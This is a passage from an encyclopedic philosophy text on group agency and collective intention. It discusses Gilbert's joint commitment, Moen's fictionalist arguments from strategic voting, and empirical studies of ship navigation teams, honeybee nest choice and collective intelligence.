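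Ludwig argues that the logical form of the collective reading doesn't require a group agent. If José and Marta lift a fallen branch off the path together, one lifting takes place and two people do it. The sentence "we lifted it" doesn't imply a third agent. The intentions behind such an action can also belong to the two people, in the form "I intend that we lift it". Ludwig suggests this wording because he finds it unclear what Searle is attributing to Marta, a single person, when he gives her an intention that begins "we intend". On Ludwig's view, a we-intention differs from other intentions in its content and isn't a special kind of mental state. Understanding it takes no concepts beyond those needed to understand one person acting alone.

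Ludwig's analysis of "we walked", if correct, shows that plural pronouns alone can't establish that there are group agents. It doesn't answer List and Pettit, who argued from groups whose judgments can differ from those of every member. Ludwig also rejects group agents because he holds that a mental state must be conscious or dispose its owner to conscious states, and he sees no reason to think that groups are conscious. Functionalists will not accept this requirement for mental states. His analysis also doesn't explain Marta's complaint. It implies that "we walked to the bank" is false in the sense she cares about, but it doesn't settle whether José owed it to her to make it true.

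### Joint commitment

Gilbert starts from Marta's complaint. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) considers two people who happen to be walking side by side, each hoping they will continue. She then supposes that both know of the other's hope, and that each even says aloud that their goal is to keep walking in the other's company. If one of them draws ahead, he is being foolish, because he is frustrating his own wish. The other may want to call out "slow down!" but may feel that she has no right to interfere. People who are out on a walk together do have that right, and know it. Gilbert concludes that shared personal goals, however public, aren't enough to make two people walk together in this sense.

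An ordinary exchange would create the missing joint commitment. One person asks if he may join the other, and she says that she'd like the company. Each has openly expressed readiness for a joint commitment, and this is common knowledge between them. In the simplest case Gilbert requires nothing more. (In other cases people first agree on a process, such as letting one of them decide, which then produces further commitments.) Unlike a pair of promises, a joint commitment binds nobody until both have spoken, and then it binds both at once. They can cancel it only together.

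Gilbert argues that José and Marta have the right to rebuke each other because each is an author of the commitment. Together they have determined what both of them ought to do. When Marta demands that José keep walking, she demands something that she, unlike a bystander, helped to lay down, and that is in that sense her own. If José turns off without a word, Marta therefore has the standing to call him back and tell him off, though it may be wiser to ask whether he is ill. Announcing "I'm going home" would not have been enough either, since he needed her agreement.

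How the rule applies depends on what the walkers understand themselves to be doing. Gilbert describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along "as long as that suits them both". Patty can stop whenever she likes, because that was part of the arrangement. People who can't go on, or say they can't, usually just tell the others, who accept that pressing them is pointless.

Gilbert also distinguishes the pair's goal from its members' goals. Marta might secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway so that they both give up, while José plans to complain about his knee. According to Gilbert, they still have the collective goal of reaching the bank, and it still gives each of them a reason to walk. Bratman objects that if neither intends to get there, their intentions would explain the walk breaking down, and a "collective goal" that isn't in anyone's plans can't explain why two people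 stay in step.

He proposes that the ordinary idea of acting together covers both what produces the coordination and what the participants owe one another. This seems the best way to understand much of the dispute. Bratman's interlocking plans explain more directly why José and Marta slow down for each other at a crossing, while Gilbert's account explains why Marta feels able to ring José that evening and ask what he was doing. But Gilbert would not accept that the obligations are an optional addition, because for her a walk without them is only two people walking near each other.

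### How much unity the "plural subject" has

Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in some way a "plural subject". The phrase sounds like a name for a group mind, and so does her phrase "pool of wills", which she describes as dedicated to a goal. Shussett reports that the philosopher David Velleman thought her plural subjects came too close to group minds.

The unity she describes is much thinner than that. José and Marta must act as the parts of a single person pursuing their goal would, but only as far as the walk is concerned. So they have a little rational unity, limited to the goal they accepted and whatever follows from it. Marta can reason "we are walking to the bank, José is falling behind, so I should wait" without consulting her private wishes. This doesn't require a shared field of experience, or much shared processing of information beyond keeping an eye on each other.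 The unity is also partly a standard that they may fail to meet. José breaks the commitment when he leaves, but he doesn't cancel it, so for Gilbert he and Marta still ought to be acting as one even when they are in different streets.

The same structure can hold for beliefs. If José says that the weather is wonderful and Marta agrees, she can later tell a friend who complains about the heat, "We think it's great." They must then try to appear to agree about the weather, whatever either privately feels. Gilbert claims that all social groups are plural subjects. A family may have no single goal, but it will have shared beliefs and principles. She accepts that the population of the United States may not be a clear example of a social group, and that an economic class often isn't one.

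By List and Pettit's standard, most plural subjects would be poor candidates for agency. Two walkers have one goal and a view about the weather, but no body of attitudes that they check and correct over the years. The pair also can't survive the loss of a member. Gilbert takes up the sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that each person in a group of two knows it would end without them, while a group of three or more can outlast any one member. A rambling club, for example, could continue to the bank without José.

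Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, criticizes the linguistic side of Gilbert's theory. Gilbert holds that a central use of "we" refers to a plural subject, existing or hoped for. Jansen argues that this view can't explain some facts of syntax, and that the intimacy people hear in the word comes from something other than joint commitment. If Jansen is right, the linguistic support for Gilbert's theory is weaker, but Gilbert could give up her account of the pronoun and keep her account of why José owes Marta an explanation.

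### Commitments people did not freely or knowingly make

Suppose Marta got José to walk with her by threatening to tell his employer a secret. He openly said yes, so Gilbert's conditions seem to hold, but many people would say that he doesn't owe it to her to keep walking and may leave whenever he safely can. Bratman lists coercion among the hard cases for anyone who thinks that shared intentions always bring obligations.

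Gilbert agrees that José may be morally free to go. She holds that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral ones, and that fairness and coercion belong to a separate morality of shared agency. On her view, even people who have agreed to do something wicked have the standing to demand that the others do their parts, though they ought not to make such demands or give in to them. This is consistent, but if José's "obligation" to his blackmailer means only that she has the standing to make demands she shouldn't make, it is hard to see why he should give it any weight. Gilbert could reply that in the normal case nothing outweighs the commitment. Critics will suspect that José's reasons to do his part in the normal case come mostly from ordinary moral considerations, such as Marta's reliance on him.

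People may also slide into a joint commitment without quite noticing. In one of Gilbert's examples, one walker keeps telling the other to choose the way. After a while she chooses without being asked, and he follows. When he takes the lead at a fork, she says in amusement that she thought she was supposed to decide, and he apologises. Gilbert says that they now have a joint principle, even if it didn't exist until her remark and his apology. It isn't clear that he ever agreed to it. Gilbert requires common knowledge, so a commitment that neither of them has noticed at all can't be joint. But a habit and an embarrassed "sorry" seem to be enough, which makes joint commitments very easy to acquire for something that one person can't give up alone. This objection to her strict rule on leaving has some force, although in small matters like this one the walkers would probably assume that either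 could call the arrangement off.

### Apes, children and the shared goal

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has studied whether only humans have this capacity. Spiegel (2026) describes Tomasello's view in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. When wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys, they spread out in ways that look like teamwork. Tomasello interprets each animal as trying to catch the monkey for itself while taking account of where the others are. His evidence is that after the kill, the chimpanzees often each try to seize the whole carcass, and the strongest usually get the most. On his interpretation, they are more like the people running to the shelter than like the dancers.

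The evidence from the hunt is inconclusive, because hunters who squabble over meat may still have had a common goal. Thieves can share the goal of robbing a bank and then fight over the money. Collaborative experiments with chimpanzees and with human infants are better suited to settling the question. Spiegel reports that comparing the two suggests humans can coordinate on a joint goal in a way that chimpanzees do not. She doesn't describe the experimental designs or give the sample sizes, so it's hard to judge how large or reliable the difference is.

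Tomasello traces the human ability to share intentions to early humans, who had to hunt together or starve. Partners learned what each role in the hunt required, no matter who filled it, and these expectations were the first shared standards. Much later, as groups grew too large for everyone to know each other, people learned standards that applied to any member of their culture. Tomasello calls the partners a "we" or a plural agent, but Spiegel reads this as only shorthand for what individuals do.

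If the findings hold up, they support the distinction that Bratman, Searle and Gilbert all draw between acting together and merely taking account of others, but they don't obviously favour any one of the three. Infants are hard for Bratman's account to accommodate, and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill has objected that very young children cooperate before they understand other minds well enough to have intentions about other people's intentions. Bratman can answer that the complicated contents of these intentions may be tacit, a matter of how a person is disposed to respond, and that he never claimed his conditions were necessary. The role standards fit Gilbert's account better, since a partner who fails to meet them has let the other down. Deciding between her and Bratman would require evidence about how children react when a partner wanders off in the middle of a game, and whether they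 react differently if the two had agreed to play.

### Becoming a person in the eyes of others

Walkers become a "we" through their own actions, and Pettit gives a similar account of larger groups. Their members first share a purpose, which he analyses much as Bratman does, in terms of what each member intends. They then jointly set up procedures that keep the group's judgments consistent, which makes the group an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, argues that this second step doesn't work, because the members could jointly make the group reason as one only if they could already act as one, and then the step would be unnecessary.

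Townsend's argument depends on what a person can intend. Someone may hope to discover by accident that her partner is having an affair, but she can't intend to, because a discovery she took an active part in wouldn't be accidental. Townsend thinks that members who let the group's reasoning replace their own are in a similar position. They become part of the group's machinery, and he doubts that anyone can intend, as an agent, to do that. This seems too strong. A judge can intend to follow the premise-based procedure, even to a verdict she disagrees with, and still be an agent as she follows it.

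Townsend's positive suggestion doesn't depend on that argument. He tentatively proposes that whether a group is a person depends partly on whether others recognise it as one. To be a person is to have a standing that carries obligations and entitlements. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel, he asks how anyone could acquire that standing alone. If a group bound itself and nobody else held it to anything, it could release itself whenever it liked. Some theorists say that individuals become trustworthy partly because others trust them before they have earned it, and a group might grow into its role in the same way. For example, when customers hold the washing-machine company to its promises, they give its staff a reason to make its replies agree. Shussett notes that Frank Hindriks also begins his account of corporate agents from the perspective of people outside the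 group.

Recognition can't be sufficient, since customers may write in good faith to a one-owner shell company that has no views besides the owner's. It isn't obviously necessary for agency either. On a functionalist view, an unrecognised smuggling ring would be an agent if it kept its plans consistent and carried them out. But outsiders who had never heard of the ring could not hold it to a promise, so Townsend's suggestion is more convincing about personhood than about agency. José and Marta need even less from outsiders, since each can hold the other to the walk.

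## The case that group agents are useful fictions

International-relations theorists often model a country as an agent. In such a model, a country might want to cut its defence budget and do so if it believes its neighbour will too. The theorists usually don't think the country itself literally wants or believes anything. Fictionalists think the same about companies, courts and political parties, and hold that the only agents are the people in them.

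### A rule that both sides accept

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than they need to understand its behaviour. For groups, this means positing a group mind only if explanations in terms of the members fail. The rule suits fictionalists, but List and Pettit also accept it and criticise other theorists for finding collective agents too easily. Both think the court meets the rule's condition because it sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its judges reject.

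They also borrow Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do from the beliefs and desires it rationally ought to have. Someone playing chess against a computer does better to ask which move would help it win than to study its circuits. But if somebody has spilled water on the keyboard, the player needs the "physical stance", which means looking at the system's parts (for a group, its members).

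The philosopher Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts List and Pettit's impossibility theorem but denies that it requires a group mind. He argues that individuals stay in control of what the group decides, even when their honest votes would conflict. Moen (2024) notes in *Collective agency and positive political theory* that political scientists who build formal models of legislatures and parties typically reject group agency for a different reason. They take the voting problems to show that groups aren't rational decision-makers, and so aren't agents.

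### How one judge can change the verdict

If all three judges vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, the court finds the washing-machine company liable. But if Judge B cares most about the verdict and wants the company to win, she votes that the contract was invalid, because her honest vote, that it was valid, would help the customer.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
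| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | no (believes yes) | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Court | no | yes | no |

The contract now fails by two votes to one, and the company wins, although no judge has changed their mind. An observer who knew the procedure and each judge's sincere beliefs would have predicted the opposite verdict. The observer would also need to know what B wanted in order to explain the actual verdict.

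B doesn't even need to know how her colleagues will vote. The company is liable only if there was both a contract and a breach, so a vote against either can never help the customer. By voting against both, B contributes nothing to a verdict she opposes.

*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) describes a case with the same structure. A committee will give a junior academic tenure if and only if she is a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks well of her research but not her teaching, and votes against her research to block tenure. Another believes the opposite and votes against her teaching, so the committee rejects both. One false vote would have been enough, as in the court case, but a member who isn't sure how the others will vote may cast one in case it is needed.

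*Groups as fictional agents* replaces the two conditions with the premises "p" and "if p then q". One false vote achieves less with these premises, because if only B votes against p, the group rejects p and accepts "if p then q", which leaves q undecided.

Members can also control a decision without lying. If Judge B chooses whether the court votes on liability or on the premises, she can decide who wins. Moen says either result is best understood as the work of whoever set the agenda.

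Groups can't easily design away these opportunities to misreport. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, voters can manipulate any voting rule that isn't a dictatorship. Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected questions. Suppose a rule accepts every combination of consistent views, always gives a complete and consistent result, and never moves the result in the opposite direction to a change in the votes. Then only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation. These theorems show that somebody nearly always has an opportunity to misreport, but not how often people do so.

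### Whether the motives do all the work

Moen also makes a stronger claim, that the outcome depends on what the members care about and not on the group's procedure. If B and C both care most about the verdict, the company wins whether the court votes on the premises or on the conclusion. They can vote honestly on the conclusion, but they lie about the premises to get the same verdict. If each cares most about a premise that they accept, the customer wins either way. If Moen is right, the members' preferences explain the outcome without a group mind.

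This works when B and C have the same kind of priority, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose B cares only about the verdict, while C mainly wants the court to declare that the company did what the contract prohibited. Under the premise-based procedure, C votes honestly, B lies about the contract, and the company wins. Now suppose the court votes on liability first and then adjusts its findings to fit. C worries that a verdict for the company would lead the court to deny the breach, so he joins A in voting for liability, and the customer wins. The judges' beliefs and priorities are the same in both cases, so the different verdicts must come from the procedure.

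Moen could accept this, because he regards procedures as part of the members' surroundings, like the rules that players respond to in a game. Such rules aren't minds, but an individual-level explanation then has to include them as well as the members' motives.

More importantly, Moen concedes in *Eliminating Group Agency* that if members simply preferred to vote honestly on every question, the procedure would settle the group's views, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. But he objects that realists haven't shown how to make people honest. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a culture in which members approve of each other's honesty, though they admit this may be hard. Moen replies that members would need to know what their colleagues sincerely thought, and that a majority who like the outcome are unlikely to disapprove of the lies that produced it.

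On this version of the argument, whether a given court is an agent depends partly on how honest its judges are. Judges who must publish their reasons, and who would be embarrassed to contradict last year's opinion, may be fairly honest, and members of a party committee less so. The examples on both sides are invented, so it is hard to say how common either kind of group is. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem don't generally describe how groups form judgments, or how they ought to. If they are right, it is also uncertain whether Moen's examples apply to real groups, since his committees vote within the same kind of model.

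*Groups as fictional agents* relies less on dishonesty. It claims that if B votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, knowing that she could have voted otherwise, she must care more about the contract than about the verdict. This protects the argument from the objection that many people are honest. But a judge may vote honestly because it is her job, without minding much whether the court agrees with her. If every possible vote is taken to reveal a preference that explains it, the explanation isn't very informative.

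### Beliefs that no member holds

One judge, Judge C, sincerely supported the court's false finding about the contract, but Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes a political party that adopts a belief none of its members hold. The three members vote on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, and on whether the party should support cutting emissions if they do. All three believe that emissions cause warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts, so they vote against the scientific claim, and the party officially denies it.

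A group agent is supposed to form beliefs that fit the evidence most of the time. People make mistakes too, but an observer can usually see why. The evidence may have been hard to get, for example. In this case, every member has the evidence and keeps it from the party. List and Pettit call members the "eyes and ears" of their group, but members, unlike a person's eyes, can deceive the group because they dislike what it might do. Moen concludes that the party looks broken from the intentional stance, and that observers can understand its denial only by looking at the members.

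A realist could question whether the party believes what it voted for. For a functionalist, one vote is weak evidence of what the party believes. If the party also moved its headquarters away from the coast and told its candidates to avoid debates with scientists, its conduct would fit a belief that emissions cause warming, combined with a wish to deny it. The party would then be insincere, but it could still be an agent. Moen says there is no good reason to suppose that the group's judgment differs from its sincere belief. That is fair for three people who vote once, but less so for a large party that makes hundreds of other decisions.

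### Reducible, redundant or unreal

People who say that group agents are "nothing but" their members may mean one of three things. They may mean that a group's attitudes are reducible, so that someone with enough information could derive them from the members' attitudes, their motives and the rules they follow. They may mean that the group's attitudes are redundant, because nobody needs to mention them to explain or predict anything. Or they may mean that the group's attitudes don't exist, in which case "the court believes that the contract was invalid" is literally false.

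These claims are independent enough to need separate arguments. The temperature of a bath reduces to the motion of molecules, but it exists, and it explains why the bather jumped out. A delivery van's shadow also exists, but nobody needs it to explain where the van goes. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as fixed to a turning sphere, although no such sphere exists.

B's lie gives the most support to reducibility, because it shows how much a group's judgment can depend on what its members want as well as what they believe. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency*, also defends reducibility, arguing that List and Pettit's case depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intentions.

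The lie also gives some support to redundancy, since an explanation of this verdict that left out B would miss the point. But it doesn't show that the court has no view about the contract. Moen reaches that conclusion through the parsimony rule. He thinks nobody is entitled to treat a group as a real agent if explanations of what it does reduce to explanations in terms of individuals. *Redundant Group Agency* is more cautious. It allows that explanations at different levels can complement one another, but argues that group-level explanations often fail to help.

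Moen thinks people can keep talking about groups as agents. He accepts the three uses of such talk that Pettit refuses to call fictions when groups are well organised. People can say "the board decided" as shorthand when nobody needs the details, they can talk this way to lend a joint decision legitimacy, and theorists can do so to model how groups deal with one another.

### Where the realist replies succeed

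Observers often know a group's policy but nothing about its members' motives. A lawyer preparing a company's next case reads the court's judgment that the contract was invalid, and advises the company that other customers with the same contract will probably lose. Two of the three judges privately think the contract was valid, but that makes no difference to her advice. The court's view therefore explains much of what happens after the judgment, even though the judges' motives explain how the court came to hold it.

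This is a good reply to the claim that group attitudes are redundant, at least for people in the lawyer's position. It doesn't count against reducibility, since a bather can use a thermometer without knowing anything about molecules. It also doesn't prove that the court's view is real, because fictionalists agree that the fiction is useful. Pettit tries to get from usefulness to reality with Dennett's theory, on which anything that people can reliably interpret as an agent is an agent. List more cautiously holds that successful interpretation is only good evidence of agency. A fictionalist will accept neither step if the parsimony rule requires a mind to be indispensable in principle and not just convenient.

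Realists also point out that members come and go while a policy stays. Suppose the washing-machine company has refused refunds on machines more than two years old under four chief executives, and every employee who helped to write the policy has left. No particular person's motives can explain why it has lasted so long. This is a problem for anyone who reduces the policy to the attitudes of named people, but less of a problem for someone who reduces it, year by year, to the attitudes of whoever holds the relevant jobs. It is a weak reply to the claim that group agents don't exist, because many things that aren't agents, such as a footpath worn by walkers, also outlast the people who keep them going.

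One possible way to test Moen's argument on real groups is to consider what happens when members are replaced. If an honest judge with the same beliefs took B's place, the court would find the company liable, so B's motives mattered. If a company's policy stays the same under new managers with quite different ambitions, it probably depends less on the managers' motives and more on the company's rules and records.

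The remaining reply is that the parsimony rule would also rule out individual minds. Neuroscientists may one day be able to explain everything Judge B does by her neurons. If a lower-level explanation is enough to rule out a mind, this one would rule out B's mind, including her motives, as well as the court's.

Moen answers that neurons aren't agents. B's neurons don't want the company to win, and they can't mislead her for their own ends. In *Redundant Group Agency* he gives the example of Linda, who rejects the evidence on climate change because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. Linda may be deceiving herself, but she doesn't contain smaller agents who know the truth and have voted to suppress it. The members of a group already have minds of their own, so a group mind would be an extra one. Without Linda's mind, nobody would have the motives that explain what she does.

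This explains how someone can apply the rule to groups without applying it to people. But it doesn't show that a system made of agents can't be an agent itself. If agency is a matter of how a system functions, scheming members make a group less reliable, and a group that found a way to control the scheming could still qualify. Rovane, for her part, would deny that a human being always houses only one agent. So the comparison with neurons is useful against anyone who infers that group attitudes don't exist merely because they are reducible. It doesn't count against reducibility itself, and it doesn't show that anyone needs group attitudes to explain what groups do. (Whether a group and its members could both cause the same event is a further problem, and a similar one arises for people and their brains.)

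### Blame and regulation without a corporate mind

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company operating it had been extremely careless about safety, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) borrows the case from Pettit to illustrate what he calls a responsibility gap. He argues that a group can itself be responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. If the ferry company met these conditions, it could take the blame that no individual deserved.

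Fictionalists can't say this, but List concedes that the gap alone doesn't prove them wrong. It may just be an unfortunate fact that the blame people deserve sometimes falls short of the harm. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. Nobody would conclude that the crowd must be to blame.

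*Against Corporate Responsibility* (Moen 2024) argues that members are responsible for what their group does because they control how it forms its attitudes. (*Redundant Group Agency* had left open whether it might be right to hold some groups responsible.) The argument is convincing when members know what they are doing. If directors who know that a pump is dangerous vote to declare it safe, blaming only the company would let them off. The argument is less convincing about the ferry, because people don't usually vote strategically to be careless. The same is true of the broken promise about spare parts, because the finance committee didn't know what it was cutting.

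A fictionalist can reply that somebody should have known. Perhaps the directors never asked who was checking the ships, or who would tell the finance committee about the company's promises. This extends individual blame to people who ran the organisation badly, even if they did nothing wrong on the day. If the individuals' combined blame still seems too small, a fictionalist has to accept that.

Regulation is less difficult for fictionalists, who can follow Dewey and let a court fine a company without deciding whether it has a mind. Fines, compensation orders and the loss of a licence give directors and investors a reason to take more care. A fictionalist can also say that the company was negligent, as shorthand for a long account of who failed to do what.

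A fictionalist can't say that a company itself deserves to suffer, so she has to justify a fine by its effects or by what the victims are owed. This matters when the punishment hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as staff who joined after the accident and lose their jobs because of the fine. Innocent IV had the same worry about excommunicating a cathedral chapter. A realist may be tempted to answer that the company is getting what it deserves, though that does little to help the new staff.

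*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating corporations as moral agents is a mistake, and that this mistake is why campaigns for corporate social responsibility achieve so little. It suggests treating social responsibility as a political goal. Campaigners who took this advice would spend less time appealing to the washing-machine company's conscience and more time trying to pass a law requiring every manufacturer to stock spare parts for ten years.

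## Evidence that groups think: memory, problem solving and collective decisions

A group might have cognitive unity without being an agent, so someone who agrees with Moen about the court could still hold that a well-drilled crew solves problems as a unit. In *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds*, Cooke, Goldstone and Rajaram note that nearly all research on memory, attention and problem solving has studied processes within individual minds. The exceptions include studies of ships' crews, couples, small teams and swarms of bees.

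### Fixing a ship's position

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995) grew out of a day in November 1980, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship on its way in to Seattle. He had come aboard to study how the engineers understood their steam plant, but he became interested in how the navigators worked out where the ship was. Close to land, a team of up to ten people does this about every three minutes:

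1. At an announced moment, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks between them. Each looks through an alidade, a device that lines up the landmark with a compass scale, and reads off the landmark's bearing, which is its direction as an angle from north.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
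3. A plotter sets each angle on a special protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, for example, the ship must be somewhere on the line running due south from the lighthouse.
4. Two lines cross at a point, which gives the position. The third line is a check, because a large triangle where the lines should meet means that somebody has made a mistake.
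5. The plotter works out where the ship should be three minutes later, and the team chooses landmarks for the next round.

The sailor at the alidade sees the lighthouse and the plotter sees the chart, but neither sees both. In a review of the book, Button describes the team members as reconciling the two. The chart and protractor also let the team draw lines instead of doing a good deal of trigonometry.

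Hutchins argues that such a system has cognitive properties that differ from those of the people in it. For example, two sailors on opposite sides of a ship can take their sightings at almost the same moment. A lone navigator who walked across between sightings would measure the angles from different places, because at ten knots a ship travels about 300 metres a minute. The team also catches mistakes that one person might miss. Hutchins (1990), in *The technology of team navigation*, discusses how the members' knowledge overlaps, and a recorder who has taken bearings himself can query an unlikely number before it reaches the chart.

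When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to correct every bearing by arithmetic. They shared out the sums haphazardly at first, but after many attempts they settled into an efficient division of labour. Nobody had planned it, and each sailor had only been trying to cope with the next number.

The plotter ends up knowing where the ship is, but he measured none of the angles and can't check them without asking someone. That counts against saying that he computes the position and everybody else just helps. However, a passenger who reads a railway timetable also relies on other people's measurements and sums, and few would say that she and the railway's planners form one mind. Hutchins's study is good evidence that a computation can be spread over several people and instruments, but it leaves open whether the system as a whole thinks.

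### Knowing who knows

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who know each other well share the work of remembering. In a transactive memory system, each member remembers different things and keeps track of who remembers what. If a husband remembers when the car was last serviced and his wife remembers the children's vaccinations, either can answer questions about both by asking the other. Each has access to more than they remember themselves, and the only extra thing they have to remember is whom to ask.

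In 1995, Liang et al. tested whether learning a task together produces such a system. They taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone recalled the procedure and built a radio in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone worked in newly formed groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

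The experimenters also analysed videotapes of the groups at work, looking for members who specialised in different parts of the procedure, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. They concluded that training together helped mainly because it produced these signs of transactive memory. This is plausible, but a group building a good radio is likely to look smooth and trusting for that reason alone. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. In the field studies, success may partly explain the trust. The radio experiment is stronger on this point because the experimenters decided who would train together.

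### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

A honeybee swarm chooses a new home without any one bee combining the scouts' reports. In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. When a scout finds a promising hole for a nest, she returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to visit it. They may then dance for it too. Once enough scouts support one site, they make a piping sound that signals the other bees to warm up for the flight.

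Seeley et al. (2011) found that scouts also discourage one another. A scout runs at a dancer, butts her and gives a short vibration called a stop signal. One signal rarely ends a dance, but the effect is cumulative. Of 40 dancers filmed closely, 23 received stop signals, and those 23 stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after their first signal.

To find out which scouts stop which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They painted the visitors to one box pink and the visitors to the other yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the choice, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, about as expected from the number of scouts of each colour. By then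 the scouts were stopping every kind of dance, probably so that all the bees would be back on the cluster for departure. In two more swarms offered only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms offered two.

Few swarms were tested, but the pattern was the same in both two-box trials. Nobody knows how a scout recognises a dancer for the other site. She probably doesn't use the paint, because scouts in other swarms also sent stop signals to unpainted bees.

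If scouts didn't target dancers for the rival site, a swarm might get stuck between two equally good sites. Suppose 60 scouts support one site and 40 support the other. If scouts butt dancers indiscriminately, each camp might lose a fifth of its members, leaving 48 and 32, so the larger camp is still 1.5 times the size of the smaller. If scouts butt only their opponents, each stopped dance requires one bee from each camp, so the two camps lose about the same number of bees. If each loses ten, 50 and 30 remain, and the larger camp is now almost 1.7 times the size of the smaller. The larger camp can then also recruit faster.

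Scouts who find a site on their own work against this, because they add equally to the support for both sites. Seeley et al. therefore built mathematical models of the whole process. A swarm facing two equal sites stayed deadlocked, with equal support for each, when stop signals were indiscriminate. When the signals were targeted, the swarm stayed deadlocked if they were rare, but settled on one of the sites at random if they exceeded a critical rate. If one site was sufficiently better than the other, the model predicted that the swarm would choose it.

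Neuroscientists use similar models to describe how primates decide, for example, which way a cloud of dots is moving. The parts correspond as follows.

| | Swarm | Neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Competing populations | scouts for each site | neurons for each option |
| Evidence | reports from visits to a site | signals from the senses |
| Leakage | scouts lose interest | activity dies down |
| Inhibition | stop signals to the other camp | connections that suppress other populations |
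| Decision | one camp reaches a quorum | one population reaches a threshold |

In Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*, the biologist Iain Couzin, who was not involved in the research, said it showed that bees and brains share a fundamental process. *Hive Minded*, a later study of foraging bees, also compares them to neurons. It finds that stop signals reduce dancing at the hive, and that the bees sending them probably don't know that the food outside has changed.

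The same kind of equations describes both cases, so the comparison is more than a figure of speech, but it covers only how a choice emerges from competing options. Two rumours in a town might compete in a similar way, with each side talking the other out of its belief, and this wouldn't show that the town was thinking. The bees' process has a better claim to be cognitive because it usually leads them to a good home and can favour a better site over a worse one, even though no scout needs to compare the two sites.

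### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists have used this pattern to measure individual intelligence for more than a century. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, studying 699 people. In the first of two experiments, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks.

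The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18 per cent. In the second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. The first factor accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in typical tests of individuals, so Woolley and her colleagues concluded that groups have a general intelligence too.

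The figure of 43 per cent is easy to misread, because it is another way of expressing the modest correlations between the tasks. If five tasks all correlate with each other at 0.28, the first factor will account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42 per cent, of the variance. Even if the tasks don't correlate at all, it will account for 20 per cent, because each task contributes a fifth of the variance. When the researchers counted only the variance that the tasks shared, the first factor accounted for 31 per cent in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second.

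The factor also predicted how well groups did on a new task, playing checkers against a computer at the end of the first experiment. Groups' scores on the factor correlated with their checkers results at 0.52. Their members' average intelligence correlated with those results at only 0.18, which wasn't statistically significant, and with the factor itself at only 0.15 across both experiments. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if the members took turns to speak instead of letting a few people dominate. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

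Members' intelligence may matter more than the observed correlation of 0.19 suggests. With 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to almost 0.5. Bates and Gupta (2016) gave groups similar tasks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing about 80 per cent of the differences between groups to their members' average IQ.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the original data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was insufficient. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that a team's performance depends on things such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills, which one number can't capture. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Barlow, in *Collective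 intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, reported that groups working online didn't show it. He concluded that performance depended more on the task and how people communicated than on how intelligent they were.

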